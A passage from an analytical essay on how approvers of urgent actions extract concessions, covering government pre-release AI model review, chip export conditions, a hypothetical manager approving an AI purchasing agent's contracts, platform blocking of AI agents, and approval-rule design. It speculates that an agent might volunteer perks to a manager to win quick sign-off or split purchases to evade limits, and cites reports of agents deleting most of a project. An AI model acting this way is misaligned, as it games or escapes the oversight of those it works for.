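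Kessler's testimony that month gives reason to doubt that cooperation is voluntary. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. He also confirmed that no other department had to sign off on a letter like the one Anthropic received. A company deciding whether to cooperate has to weigh the burden of a review before launch against the risk of a shutdown afterwards.

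In August the White House settled the framework for its review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the government would have 30 days to examine a model before release, and that officials from several offices would take part. The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. The review leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The White House still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

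Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which argues that these steps amount to a licence that Congress never authorised. The think tank consistently criticises Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It worries that, without public rules, officials could favour one company over another or demand changes to a model's output, though it gives no example of either.

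A 30-day review before launch reduces one source of hold-up, because officials can raise problems before customers depend on a model. But the developer has already paid for training by then. Companies at the August meeting were reportedly encouraged to submit models as close to release as possible. This gives officials a more accurate picture of what the public will use, but the developer has made nearly all of its investment by the time officials decide.

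### How well did the conditions fit the reasons?

The connection and proportionality tests from the American permit cases don't apply to export licences or company restructurings, but they are useful for comparing what each approver obtained. Microsoft is a separate case because a business partner doesn't have to justify its demands by pointing to a public harm.

| Condition | Reason for the approval power | Fit |
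|---|---|---|
| The charity keeps control of OpenAI and can halt a release | Protect the charity's mission and assets | Close |
| OpenAI stays in California | The same | Weak |
| Government receives 15% of H20 and MI308 revenue | Keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers | None |
| Testing and sales limits for later chips | Limit China's military use of advanced chips | Fairly close |
| Anthropic blocks Amazon's technique | Stop hostile users from bypassing safeguards | Close, but perhaps out of proportion |
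| Officials test Anthropic's later models early | Find dangerous abilities before release | Close |
| Anthropic provides computing power and research teams | The same | Partial |

The revenue share is the hardest to justify on security grounds. Paying the US Treasury 15% of a chip's price doesn't make the chip less useful in a supercomputer, so the payment couldn't make the H20 safe to sell if it was too dangerous. If it was already safe enough, there was no security reason to charge. The administration argued that the H20 was obsolete and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. These are reasons to grant the licence, not to charge for it. A charge high enough to discourage sales would have reduced the number of chips reaching China, but the government negotiated its percentage down so that sales could go ahead.

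Anthropic's new classifier is clearly related to the government's concern, so the dispute is over whether the government's response was proportionate to the risk. If Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could produce the same exploit, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from Chinese military intelligence. The shutdown makes more sense if officials feared that other jailbreaks would follow and unlock abilities that no rival model had. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on that measure.

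The promise of computing power is harder to judge because Anthropic hasn't said how much it will provide. Enough to test its own models would be in proportion to the risk they create, but supporting government research on other companies' models would be more like making one shop pay for a whole road junction. AI developers also can't find out in advance what the government will ask for, because it hasn't published its framework, whereas George Sheetz could look up El Dorado County's road fee before he bought his land.

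## How could those who approve urgent AI actions extract concessions?

Besides governments and business partners, AI companies deal with people who sign off on AI agents' spending. Any company that lets an agent spend money will usually want this sign-off for larger commitments. If the agent has already spent something by then, the person signing off holds an after-the-fact approval right.

### Ten hours to sign

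Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy computing capacity for its research teams. The agent may spend up to $60,000 on its own, but a manager has to sign any contract that commits the company further. One night a supplier offers ten hours on idle machines at a good price and asks for a $60,000 deposit to hold them. Another customer would otherwise take them, so the agent pays the deposit and sends the contract to the manager on duty.

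If she signs at once, the machines are worth 100 to the research team, after any remaining payments. Every hour of delay costs the team 9. After ten hours the offer lapses, and the company is left with a credit worth 10. The figures are the same as in the 60/100/10 project, with hours in place of days. If she signs promptly, the company gains 40.

The manager can also wait. As before, an equal split gives her 4.5 for each hour she can stall, or 45 for all ten hours, and the purchase then loses 5. Up to 25 of the 45 is hold-up, because she could have got at most 20 if the agent had asked before paying the deposit.

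The agent's spending limit caps what the agent can lose by itself, but it also means that the deposit is already a sunk cost when the manager first sees the request.

### What could the manager ask for, and who would pay?

A manager who took cash for a signature would risk her job and probably a prosecution. As with the officials who grant permits, a concession would more likely take some other form:

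| Concession | What the manager might ask for | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A contract for a friend's firm | The company |
| Favours | Some of the computing time for her own project | The research team |
| Appointments | A place for an ally on the team's steering group | Better candidates, and the company |
| Information | Another department's plans or budget | That department |
| Policy changes | Support for exempting her own purchases from audit | Everyone the audits protect |
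| Wider approval powers | The right to sign for all computing contracts | Every team that later needs a signature |

The agent has no money of its own, so it can offer only what its owner lets it use, such as a budget, a place in a queue or access to data. The people who run the research team can offer more. In either case, much of the burden may fall on somebody who isn't part of the bargain.

The team's loss from a delay usually limits what an approver can take, but that limit no longer applies when others bear most of the cost. Suppose the manager can stall for eight hours, which would cost the team 72. The team would never pay her more than 72 in cash. But if she asked it to support a policy change that would cost the team 5 and the rest of the company 200, it would agree, because 5 is much less than 72. The company would then lose more than the machines were worth.

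Some concessions do the company little harm. If the manager takes a few hours of computing time and her project uses them as well as the other team would have, the company has only moved capacity from one team to another. The company is harmed when capacity is put to worse use, when it ends up with worse appointments or rules, and when people forgo purchases because they expect a demand.

An AI agent might give in more easily than a person would. The AI sellers in Yao and colleagues' experiment accepted offers far below their costs once they had spent their money. But those agents were dealing with a buyer in a single transaction, and nobody has shown that a purchasing agent would give in to its own company's manager in the same way.

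### What would make extraction likely?

The manager's bargaining position depends first on whether anyone else can sign. If any one of three managers could approve the contract, the team could go to a colleague who answered sooner, but if all three had to approve it, each could stall.

A time limit would also weaken her bargaining position. The supplier sets the only deadline in the example, and by then the purchase has lost nearly all its value. If the company required an answer within two hours, she could threaten a loss of only 18 and would get 9.

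The manager is safest when nobody asks her to explain a delay. She would normally have to give a reason for refusing, but not for leaving a message unopened, and the team may not be sure whether she is stalling or in a meeting. She may not need to make a demand. She could mention that she is very busy this evening and would get to the contract sooner if someone took over her budget report.

A manager can better judge how much to demand if she can see what is at stake. If a request states that the team is losing 9 an hour, she knows roughly what her signature is worth. This information would be hard to leave out, because an honest manager needs it to decide which request to open first.

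The last condition is a low risk of exposure. Suppose losing her job would cost the manager 600. A concession worth 36 to her is then worth demanding only if the chance of exposure is below 6%, and one worth 4.5 only if the chance is below 0.75%. These figures alone would make large demands more tempting, but a small demand is probably much harder to detect, since an hour's delay looks normal and a team that has lost 4.5 may not bother to complain.

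These conditions come from bargaining theory, and no experiment has established how much each matters when an AI agent starts the action. Evidence from human approvers supports the first condition best. For example, Ugandan firms with better alternatives paid smaller bribes.

### How could small demands add up to lasting influence?

A manager who gets 4.5 from each of 20 urgent requests a week collects 90, twice the most she could get from one purchase. Suppose the requests come from 20 teams, and a formal complaint would take time and goodwill worth 20 to the team that makes it. A complaint would save the teams that much between them within two days, but the team that complained would itself save only 4.5 a week, so it might hope that another team will complain first.

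Money and favours are soon used up, but some other concessions make the next demand easier. If an approver gains wider powers, more teams depend on them. If their ally gets another approving post, those teams lose an alternative approver. Inside information helps the approver see which requests are most urgent, and an exemption from audits makes them less likely to be caught.

Suppose a manager signs for 10% of a company's urgent purchases, and each month uses her position to increase that share by a tenth of its current size. She would sign for about 31% after a year and about 98% after two. I made up this growth rate, and other managers would probably resist long before she reached 98%. But no one would have to agree to a large change in any month.

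AI agents could speed up purchasing. An agent can find and start purchases at any hour, and a company can run many agents at once, while the number of people allowed to sign may hardly change. More of the company's business would then pass through a few approvers.

Agents might also offer concessions that nobody has asked for. An agent that studies which past requests were approved quickly might find that the manager signs within minutes if a purchase includes some capacity for her own project. It could then include that capacity every time. English developers had a similar reason to volunteer gifts when planners were free to reward them. The manager could truthfully say that she had never demanded anything, and might not know why the offers kept coming.

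### The purchases that nobody makes

An agent that expects the manager to take 45 won't pay the deposit, so the company misses a gain of 40. The manager never receives a request, so the company has no record of a delay, a demand or a complaint. Its average approval time may even improve, because the purchases most exposed to stalling are no longer submitted for approval.

If the agent doesn't know which manager will be on duty, it drops the less profitable purchases first. Suppose 40% of managers would take half of whatever depends on their signature, and the rest would sign at once. For the machines worth 100, the agent expects to give up 18 and still gain 22, so it goes ahead. If the machines were worth only 70, the purchase would gain the company 10 before any concession, but 60 would depend on the signature once the agent had paid the deposit. A stalling manager would take 30, so the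 expected concession of 12 would exceed the gain and the agent wouldn't buy.

An agent might instead choose a worse deal that puts less money at risk. If another supplier charges 85 but wants no deposit, the company can wait for a manager's ordinary approval and still gain 15. The accounts would show an expensive purchase that went smoothly, but not that the company could have gained 40.

AI agents seem capable of this foresight. When the buyer set the final price in Yao and colleagues' games, sellers without a binding option almost never spent 8 to add 12 to the product's value. They gave up a joint gain of 4 because they expected the buyer to keep the benefit.

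A manager's careful review mainly deters purchases the company doesn't need, so the company loses nothing when agents skip them. But a manager who takes half of what is at stake deters good purchases too.

### Is there evidence that this happens?

The manager and her demands are hypothetical, but theory and what people have done with similar powers give some reason to take such demands seriously. Officers on Indonesian roads charged drivers who couldn't deliver without passing them, and the landlord in *Kendall* allegedly demanded higher rent in exchange for his consent. Neither case involved an AI agent or a colleague in the same company.

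A company could look for signs of extraction by checking its records for whether a manager signs faster for teams that have recently done her a favor, or whether agents start fewer purchases when she is on duty. Either pattern could have an innocent cause. She might know those teams' work better, or she might mostly work at night, when fewer purchases are needed.

### Platforms as approvers

The approver of an AI agent's action may also be another company. For example, a shopping agent that works inside a customer's account needs the shop to let it in. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model this as a hold-up problem and ask who should decide whether people may use an AI agent to do what they can already do by hand in their accounts.

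In their model, a user sets up tasks and checks the results, an agent provider adapts its software to a platform, and the platform maintains its logins, fraud checks and servers. All three make these investments before they bargain, and a contract can't fix how much they spend. Each investment makes the others more productive. Automated use also creates risks, such as leaked data or overloaded servers, which fall as the agent provider invests more.

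The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which Hart and Moore also used. Suppose that together they produce 120. The user and the platform could produce 60 without the agent, and the agent provider and the platform could produce 30 without the user's preparation. The division then depends on what the user and the agent provider could do if the platform didn't cooperate:

| | Platform can block the agent | User has a right to use the agent |
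|---|---|---|
| User and agent without the platform's cooperation | 0 | 30 |
| User's share | 40 | 45 |
| Agent provider's share | 25 | 30 |
| Platform's share | 55 | 45 |

The user and the agent provider each get a sixth of what they could produce without the platform's cooperation. If they have a right to go ahead, that amount grows with their investments, so they have more reason to invest. That amount is zero if the platform can block them, however much they invest.

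Zhang and Xu compare three regimes. Under Platform Control, the platform may exclude any agent. Under User Control, the user may employ any agent within the account's limits. User Control reduces hold-up but leaves a safety problem, because the agent provider pays the whole cost of making its software safer and gets only a third of the benefit. Under Certified Delegation, the platform must admit any agent that the user has authorised and that meets a set risk standard, but may block the rest.

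### What do the simulations add?

With parameter values chosen for illustration, Zhang and Xu find that Platform Control loses 19.5% of the welfare that ideal investments would produce, User Control loses 17.5%, and Certified Delegation loses 9.5%. They stress that these are not estimates for any real platform.

The simulations suggest that the veto reduces investment only slightly. The agent provider invests 1.01 under Platform Control and 1.08 under User Control, compared with an ideal of 1.89. Removing the veto makes little difference because the agent provider still has to share most of what its investment produces.

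Certified Delegation does better mainly because the standard pushes the agent provider's investment up to 1.96. The provider would choose to spend less, and Zhang and Xu suggest that it might need subsidies or other help. Their model also uses one figure for spending on safety and on performance, so a stricter safety standard automatically produces a more capable agent. In practice, safety spending on things like better audit logs doesn't help a shopping agent compare prices.

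The agent provider invested less under Platform Control than under User Control in all 14 variants of the model. The model's assumptions already imply this result, so the variants aren't independent evidence for it. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper lists an output of 12.4 for the ideal investments, but its formula gives about 16.8.

Zhang and Xu also attach dollar amounts to two simulations named after real disputes. In the simulation based on online shopping, certification adds $2.8 billion a year. That figure comes from scaling the model to an assumed value of $50 billion a year and does not measure what the actual dispute costs.

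### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

The shopping dispute began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser that can log in to a customer's account and start purchases. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

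Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it on August 4. According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues' *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (2026), the court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and Californian laws on computer misuse. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that when the agent acts for a user, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

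Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended complaint on September 21 that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service.

Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. The first two objections are about security, while the third is at least partly about how Amazon sells. Blocking an agent can serve both purposes, so the motive is hard to establish.

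The August ruling moved the law on computer misuse towards what Zhang and Xu call User Control. But Amazon can still block an agent by technical means, as Muse's users found. So far Amazon seems to be refusing access rather than extracting concessions, since it reportedly demanded that Meta leave Amazon out, not that Meta pay to stay. Comet can also be used on other sites, so only the work of adapting it to Amazon is exposed to hold-up by Amazon.

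### WeChat and Doubao

The other dispute concerns a phone assistant that can operate other companies' apps for the user. It is powered by Doubao, an AI tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. In December 2025, users of a prototype phone reported that the messaging app WeChat closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might have been responsible.

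ByteDance has since started asking for permission, and developers can now choose which pages and actions to open to its assistant. In September, Hsiao (2026) reported in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* that apps were still keeping the assistant out. By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. Tencent, which owns WeChat, is behind 65 of them. ByteDance says the assistant won't operate the apps that refused.

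The published list doesn't give reasons. It includes large banks, which have obvious security concerns, and competing AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi, which may not want to help a rival. Other apps could have both motives.

The timing resembles the sequence in Zhang and Xu's model. The second phone went on sale on September 16, about four weeks before the consultation on permissions ended, so ByteDance and its hardware partner had paid to develop it before they knew which apps would cooperate. That gave the apps a chance to demand something in return for cooperating. Yicai Global reports refusals but no such demands, and Zhang and Xu don't document any extracted concessions in either dispute.

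### What restrains an employee?

Unlike a platform, which answers to its own shareholders, a manager who tries to extract concessions can lose her job. Her employer can see what the research team achieves, and may base her bonus on the company's results. She also deals with the same teams every week, and they can refuse to help her later. Together these pressures may stop most managers from trying, especially since many people in business are reluctant to exploit each other, as the pen wholesalers in Chennai showed.

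Records may add to the deterrent. A company can keep everything its agent sends and receives, so a manager who made a written demand to the agent would leave evidence. Records do less to discourage her from simply waiting.

Repeated dealings can also make extraction easier. A manager who is familiar with a team knows what it can offer and whether it will keep quiet, and a favour that she can return next month is safer than an immediate payment. The Indonesian truck drivers made regular trips and still had to pay, with a small discount at best.

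This objection is therefore weaker against small demands that look like ordinary delays than against large, obvious ones, because nobody can dismiss a manager for a demand they haven't noticed.

### Approval given too readily

So far, the documented problem with approving AI agents' actions is that people approve too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most described agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked something, and the rest described flaws that could let this happen.

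How users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, for instance by turning on "YOLO mode", when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was agreeing to. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. These causes overlap with each other and with failures of the models and their software controls, which contributed to more of the reports.

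One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues found that users couldn't recover everything in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls the same habit "approval fatigue" but doesn't measure it.

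This is good evidence that careless approval causes harm, but it can't show that extraction is rare. The users in these reports were mostly approving the work of their own agents, so they had nobody to extract a concession from. Zhong and colleagues also looked only for misuse of files, so their data wouldn't have included a manager who delayed a purchase until she got a favour.

Careless approval and extraction can occur together. A tired manager may approve dozens of routine requests without reading them and still notice the one that a team badly needs. Attempts to fix careless approval could also make extraction easier. If a company responds to an accident by requiring one senior manager to examine every large purchase, she becomes the only approver and has a good excuse for delay.

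### When refusing looks expensive

An early commitment can also put pressure on the approver. Suppose the manager reads the contract and finds that the machines would be worth only 45, because the team needs far fewer than the agent assumed. The company has already spent 60 and can't get it back. Refusing now would leave it with a credit worth 10, while signing would give it 45, so she should sign. The company then loses 15 on a purchase that she would have refused if the agent had asked first.

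She might sign even if the machines were worth less than 10, because a lapsed deposit is easy to see in the accounts and might look like her fault, while a poor purchase may go unnoticed. An agent can cause all this without intending to, just by acting quickly within its spending limit and asking for the signature afterwards.

Which side is under pressure depends largely on who is held responsible for the loss. If the deposit comes out of the research team's budget and nobody questions the delay, the manager has little reason to hurry. If she is blamed for every deposit that lapses, she is under pressure to approve the purchase, and the agent benefits from having paid early, much as an early start protects the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. But blaming her for lapsed deposits also gives her a reason to approve purchases she should refuse.

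## Which approval rules limit extraction while keeping the power to refuse?

A company could stop its managers from extracting concessions by letting its AI agents buy without approval, but then nobody could stop a bad purchase. Less drastic rules reduce the sum that depends on consent, the time an approver can stall, or the share the approver can take. Most of them also weaken the review, so a company has to know what the review is worth before choosing a rule.

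### How long should a review take?

Suppose 2% of actions would each cause harm of 1,000, and each day of delay costs 9. Without any review, the expected harm is 20 per action. A longer review catches more of the harmful actions but costs more in delay:

| Review | Harmful actions caught | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One day | 80% | 4 | 9 | 13 |
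| Two days | 90% | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The one-day review is best, and the two-day review is no better than no review. The first day prevents 16 of harm, so it is worth having if a day of delay costs less than 16. The second day prevents only 2 more. If delay cost 1 a day, the two-day review would be best, with a total cost of 4.

These figures assume that the approver spends the time reviewing. If she has two days but needs only one, she can bargain over whether to use the second, and an equal split would give her 4.5 for not using it. A one-day limit would prevent this bargaining and lower the total cost from 20 to 13.

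### Permission for a whole class of actions

Some actions aren't worth reviewing one by one. If only 0.5% were harmful, the expected harm without review would be 5, while a one-day review would cost 10 in total. A company can then give standing permission, which approves a defined class of actions in advance, so those actions don't need an individual approver's consent.

American law comes close to this for changes to mobile phone masts. Under a 2012 statute quoted by the FCC, the telecoms regulator, a state or local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change to an existing mast that doesn't substantially alter its dimensions. The applicant still has to file a request, so officials can check that the change qualifies.

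England goes further by letting registered tradespeople certify some of their own building work. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, found that self-certification reduced the pressure on inspectors but made the system rely more on outside assurance.

The permission weakens oversight because nobody examines the individual actions it covers. An agent could also split one large purchase into ten small ones that each qualify, so the permission needs a limit on total spending as well as on each purchase.

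Letting someone take only the first step without approval can make hold-up worse, as with the agent that could pay the deposit but not sign the contract. The company would do better to let the agent complete small purchases alone and require it to ask before paying anything towards large ones.

### Asking before the money is spent

Asking for approval before investing lowers the sum that depends on consent, which cuts the payment in the 60/100/10 project from 45 to 20. Developers in Los Angeles can buy early approval, because some landowners get all the permits for a building and then sell the land with the permits attached. In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) compared listings of the same properties with and without permits and found that developers paid 50% more for vacant land with approved permits, or about $48 more per square foot.

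Preapproved projects were also more likely to be finished within four years of the developer buying the site, at a rate about 10 percentage points above the 35% for similar projects without permits. This result is less certain than the price difference because it comes from comparing different projects, and landowners may have sought permits for the easier ones.

Soltas and Gruber attribute much of the higher price of land sold with a permit to waiting time, so the price difference doesn't measure extraction. The landowner has to wait instead of the developer, but has less to lose if the city refuses, because land without a permit still has more potential buyers than a half-finished block of flats.

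With early approval, the approver judges a plan rather than the finished result. Approval can also come too late for an urgent purchase, such as the agent's overnight computing deal. The manager could instead agree in the afternoon that the agent may buy up to ten hours of computing overnight below a set price. Like an option contract, this fixes the terms before anyone commits money.

### Spending in stages, or getting the money back

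If the investor can't get full approval first, they can commit less before asking. Suppose the investor spends 10 of the 60 on plans that have no other use, then asks for consent before spending the other 50. Consent is now worth 50, and an equal split gives the approver 25. Only 5 of that is hold-up, compared with 25 when the investor spends everything first.

English developers can seek approval in principle by applying for outline planning permission. The National Audit Office's *Planning for Homes* (2008) notes that they then need further work and another application before they can build. Outline permission protects them only if the second decision is limited to details. Otherwise, the council can bargain again after the developer has spent more. This arrangement weakens oversight because the council approves the principle before it has seen the details.

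A refundable deposit has a similar effect. If the supplier would return 50 of the 60, the manager's signature would be worth 50 instead of 90. The supplier will probably charge for this, but a manager who discovers that the purchase is a mistake can then refuse it at a loss of 10 instead of 50, so she is under less pressure to sign.

### What should happen when time runs out?

A time limit reduces how long an approver can stall, but its effect on bargaining depends on what follows if the approver doesn't answer. Suppose the manager has two hours to decide on the computing purchase, which loses 9 an hour:

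| If she hasn't answered after two hours | Loss her silence threatens | Payment under an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase goes ahead | 18 | 9 |
| A second manager decides and signs at once | 18 | 9 |
| The company treats it as refused | 90 | 45 |

Treating silence as refusal protects against careless approval but does not limit extraction. Treating silence as approval limits only what the approver can gain by staying silent, because she can still threaten to refuse before the two-hour deadline.

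Many governments use automatic approval, which grants a request if the authority misses its deadline. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), which covers permission to provide services, an authority can extend its deadline once and must explain why. If it doesn't respond by then, the authorisation "shall be deemed to have been granted", although countries can make exceptions. The FCC also treats a request for the mast changes described above as granted if the local government doesn't decide within 60 days.

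California's Permit Streamlining Act applies the same principle to building projects. Until June 2025, if an agency missed its deadline, the applicant had to warn it, and the agency then got a final 60 days to act. A new law removed this step, so approval now follows automatically (Huckelbridge 2025, *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved*). A Californian appeal court has upheld homeowners' permits because they counted as approved under the act (Golub 2021).

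Approving projects automatically when a deadline passes can let bad ones through unexamined. When Texas introduced a 30-day limit for decisions on certain development plans in 2019, an official in the city of Richardson said that plans not decided in time would be approved even if they contained errors or broke the city's code, according to Community Impact's *New state law places deadline on Richardson to review development plans* (2019).

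Automatic approval can also deprive neighbours of a chance to object. In a case before the Santa Barbara Superior Court, objectors argued that the notice given before an automatic approval had not met constitutional requirements. Near the California coast, a project that gets local approval this way may still be appealed to the state's Coastal Commission.

### Do time limits speed up decisions or cause refusals?

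The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Time's up* argues for time limits on housing permits but acknowledges that the evidence is limited. It also warns of "denial by deadline", in which officials refuse complicated applications to prevent their automatic approval.

In England, the government set a target of 13 weeks for deciding large housing applications and tied about £68 million a year in grants to meeting its planning targets. The National Audit Office found that the share of decisions made within 13 weeks rose from 37% in 2002–03 to 67% in 2007–08. But in the 11 councils it visited, 98% of refusals met the target, compared with only 49% of approvals.

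That gap could mean that councils refused projects to save time, which the auditors noted was one way to meet the target. It could also mean that bad applications are quicker to decide. Without figures on how often the same councils refused projects before the target was set, nobody can tell how many refusals the target caused.

The audit describes other ways around the target more clearly. Developers said councils had a reason to delay registering applications, because the 13 weeks started only at registration. Councils could also ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit, or approve a project and leave unresolved issues as conditions. Once a council had missed the target, it had little reason to hurry. In a sample of 100 approvals, those that missed the target took another 27.6 weeks on average.

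A time limit is also weaker if applicants can waive it. The UK government's *Planning applications in England* (2026) reports that councils decided 91% of major applications "on time" in early 2026 but only 19% within 13 weeks. Most of the difference comes from longer timetables that applicants had agreed to. Many large projects need the extra time, but an applicant who otherwise expects a refusal may have little choice but to agree, so the extension can itself be a concession.

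California therefore allows only one agreed extension, of up to 90 days, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 65957*. The Texas bill went further by barring authorities from asking for a waiver, according to *HB 3167*, the House Research Organization's analysis for legislators.

Texas cities gained time in other ways. According to training material from UT Law CLE, they required studies before filing, made preliminary meetings compulsory and set fixed filing dates. Some cities also decided that the limit didn't apply to site plans. In the Texas House Committee on Resolutions Calendars' *Request for written opinion concerning HB 3167* (2022), state representative Ryan Guillen called this a deliberate misreading. He also asked how an applicant could use an automatic approval when a county clerk still had to record the plan.

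Some of these responses have an innocent explanation. According to the City of Arlington's *Arlington to implement changes driven by new state laws*, developers used to submit plans, get comments and resubmit several times. A city with 30 days to decide has less time to help an applicant fix a plan, so a strict limit can eliminate useful negotiation as well as stalling.

California had a bigger loophole. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), an agency did not have to act on a project until it agreed that the environmental review was complete, which stalled many projects. The 2025 law closed this loophole for some housing by exempting it from that review and requiring a decision within 30 days after consultation with Native American tribes ends.

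Some evidence from Arizona suggests that limits save time. The Common Sense Institute (2025), an advocacy group, credits the state's Permit Freedom Act with cutting permitting and development times by 7.1% to 17.7%. In the seven places it reviewed, the time to close out residential permits fell by 37%, from 200 days in 2022 to 126 in 2024. That drop is larger than the effect credited to the Act, so other changes probably helped too.

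A regulator can decide faster without refusing more applications. England's Building Safety Regulator, which must approve high-rise buildings before construction starts, has a legal limit of 12 weeks. In August 2025 it took a median of 43 weeks to approve new buildings and approved 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). In the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026, the median had fallen to 20 weeks and the approval rate had risen to 95%, according to the regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

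The limit can't explain this improvement, because it was already in force when decisions took 43 weeks. The regulator points to changes in how it handles applications and says well-prepared ones move about 50% faster.

### When should silence mean refusal?

Automatic approval makes sense only if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is smaller than the value of letting it go ahead. If 2% of actions are harmful and letting an action go ahead is worth 90, this holds if each harmful action does less than 4,500 in damage.

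Suppose that only one action in 1,000 is harmful, but it does 1,000,000 in damage. An agent's request to delete a company's only backup might be an example. Without review, the expected harm per action is 1,000. A one-day review that catches 80% of harmful actions leaves 200 in expected harm and adds 9 in delay costs, for a total of 209. A two-day review that catches 90% leaves 100 in expected harm and adds 18 in delay costs, for a total of 118.

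Refusing costs only 90 even if the investor has already spent the money, so the approver should refuse after either review. If a third day of review raised the share caught to 95%, the total cost of approving would fall to 77, which is 13 less than the cost of refusing, so the approver should approve. But if the investor hadn't yet spent the 60, the approver should still refuse, because refusing would cost only 40.

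For actions like these, silence has to count as refusal, or at least keep the action on hold. The European directive lets countries drop automatic approval when there are overriding reasons of public interest. Luxembourg, for example, excludes waste management and pollution control from automatic approval.

Automatic approval is also risky when applicants can send many requests at once. Before a new levy took effect in October 2026, applications to the Building Safety Regulator rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to 6. If silence had meant approval, some towers might have gone ahead without review because staff were too busy. AI agents could produce a bigger rush, on purpose or by accident.

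Passing an overdue request to a second approver limits stalling without giving up the review. In California, an applicant can use a private reviewer if the local review of certain housing plans takes more than 30 days, according to Kassouni Law (2026). In England, the government can let applicants bypass a slow council and apply to the national Planning Inspectorate. The second approver needs enough time and knowledge to review the request, and a small company may not have anyone like that available overnight.

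### Written reasons and a quick appeal

A rule against stalling doesn't constrain an approver who can refuse without explanation, because they can extract even more by threatening to refuse. If unjustified refusals can be overturned on appeal, the approver can threaten only delay. With an appeal that took two hours, the research team would lose 18 from an unjustified refusal instead of 90, and the manager could expect to extract 9 instead of 45. An appeal that took ten hours wouldn't help, because the team would still lose the full 90.

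Appeals are often slow in practice. The Planning Inspectorate's *Working together to make delivery a reality* (2025) gives a recent 12-month average of 27 weeks in England, against targets of 20 weeks for appeals in writing and 26 for those with a hearing or inquiry. Warth's *The planning marathon* (2026) reports that the inspectorate has since become quicker. A developer who is paying interest on a site may still accept a doubtful condition rather than appeal.

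Written reasons make appeals easier to decide because the approver has to name a defect that someone else can check. In Texas, a city that rejects a plan has to cite the law it relies on. According to the House Research Organization's analysis, the bill would also require the authority to justify its decision in court by clear and convincing evidence. This standard strengthens the applicant's position, but it may also force a city to approve a plan despite good doubts that it can't prove.

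Appeals can also make approvers too lenient. An English council risks losing its exclusive control over planning applications if inspectors overturn more than 10% of its decisions. The government acted under this rule against nine councils in June 2026, and against one other earlier. The rule discourages groundless refusals, but a council can also stay below 10% by approving doubtful projects, because applicants don't appeal when they get what they asked for.

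A company could avoid some of this by having appeal panels review a sample of approvals too. It should also keep a potentially catastrophic action on hold until the appeal ends, even though this leaves the approver more power to delay.

### What if any of several people can approve?

If any of three managers can sign, none can take a large share, because the team can go to another. This rule also doesn't require the company to prove that anyone demanded anything.

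The applicant can also use this choice to find the most lenient approver. Suppose each of three managers independently catches 80% of harmful actions. If an agent can keep asking until someone says yes, the chance that all three refuse a harmful action is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the expected harm rises from 4 to almost 10. If the agent learns that one manager catches only 30%, it can go straight to that manager, and the expected harm is 14.

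In England, a 1984 law allowed private firms to compete with council building inspectors, and builders could choose between them. Many preferred private firms because they were faster and more flexible. About 80 such firms now operate alongside the councils' services.

The Building Control Independent Panel concluded that commercial pressure encourages both kinds of inspector to check less rigorously and avoid enforcement. It said nobody designing a system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator. The panel relied on submissions, meetings and visits, and didn't measure how many more defects inspectors would catch if builders couldn't choose them. But its explanation is plausible, because an inspector who refuses too often loses customers.

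The panel wants an independent body to assign building control work in future. According to Planning Portal's *Building control at a turning point* (2026), the body would assign it on the basis of competence, capacity and risk instead of the client's preference. This would stop builders from shopping around, but each builder would again depend on a single approver, who could delay approval.

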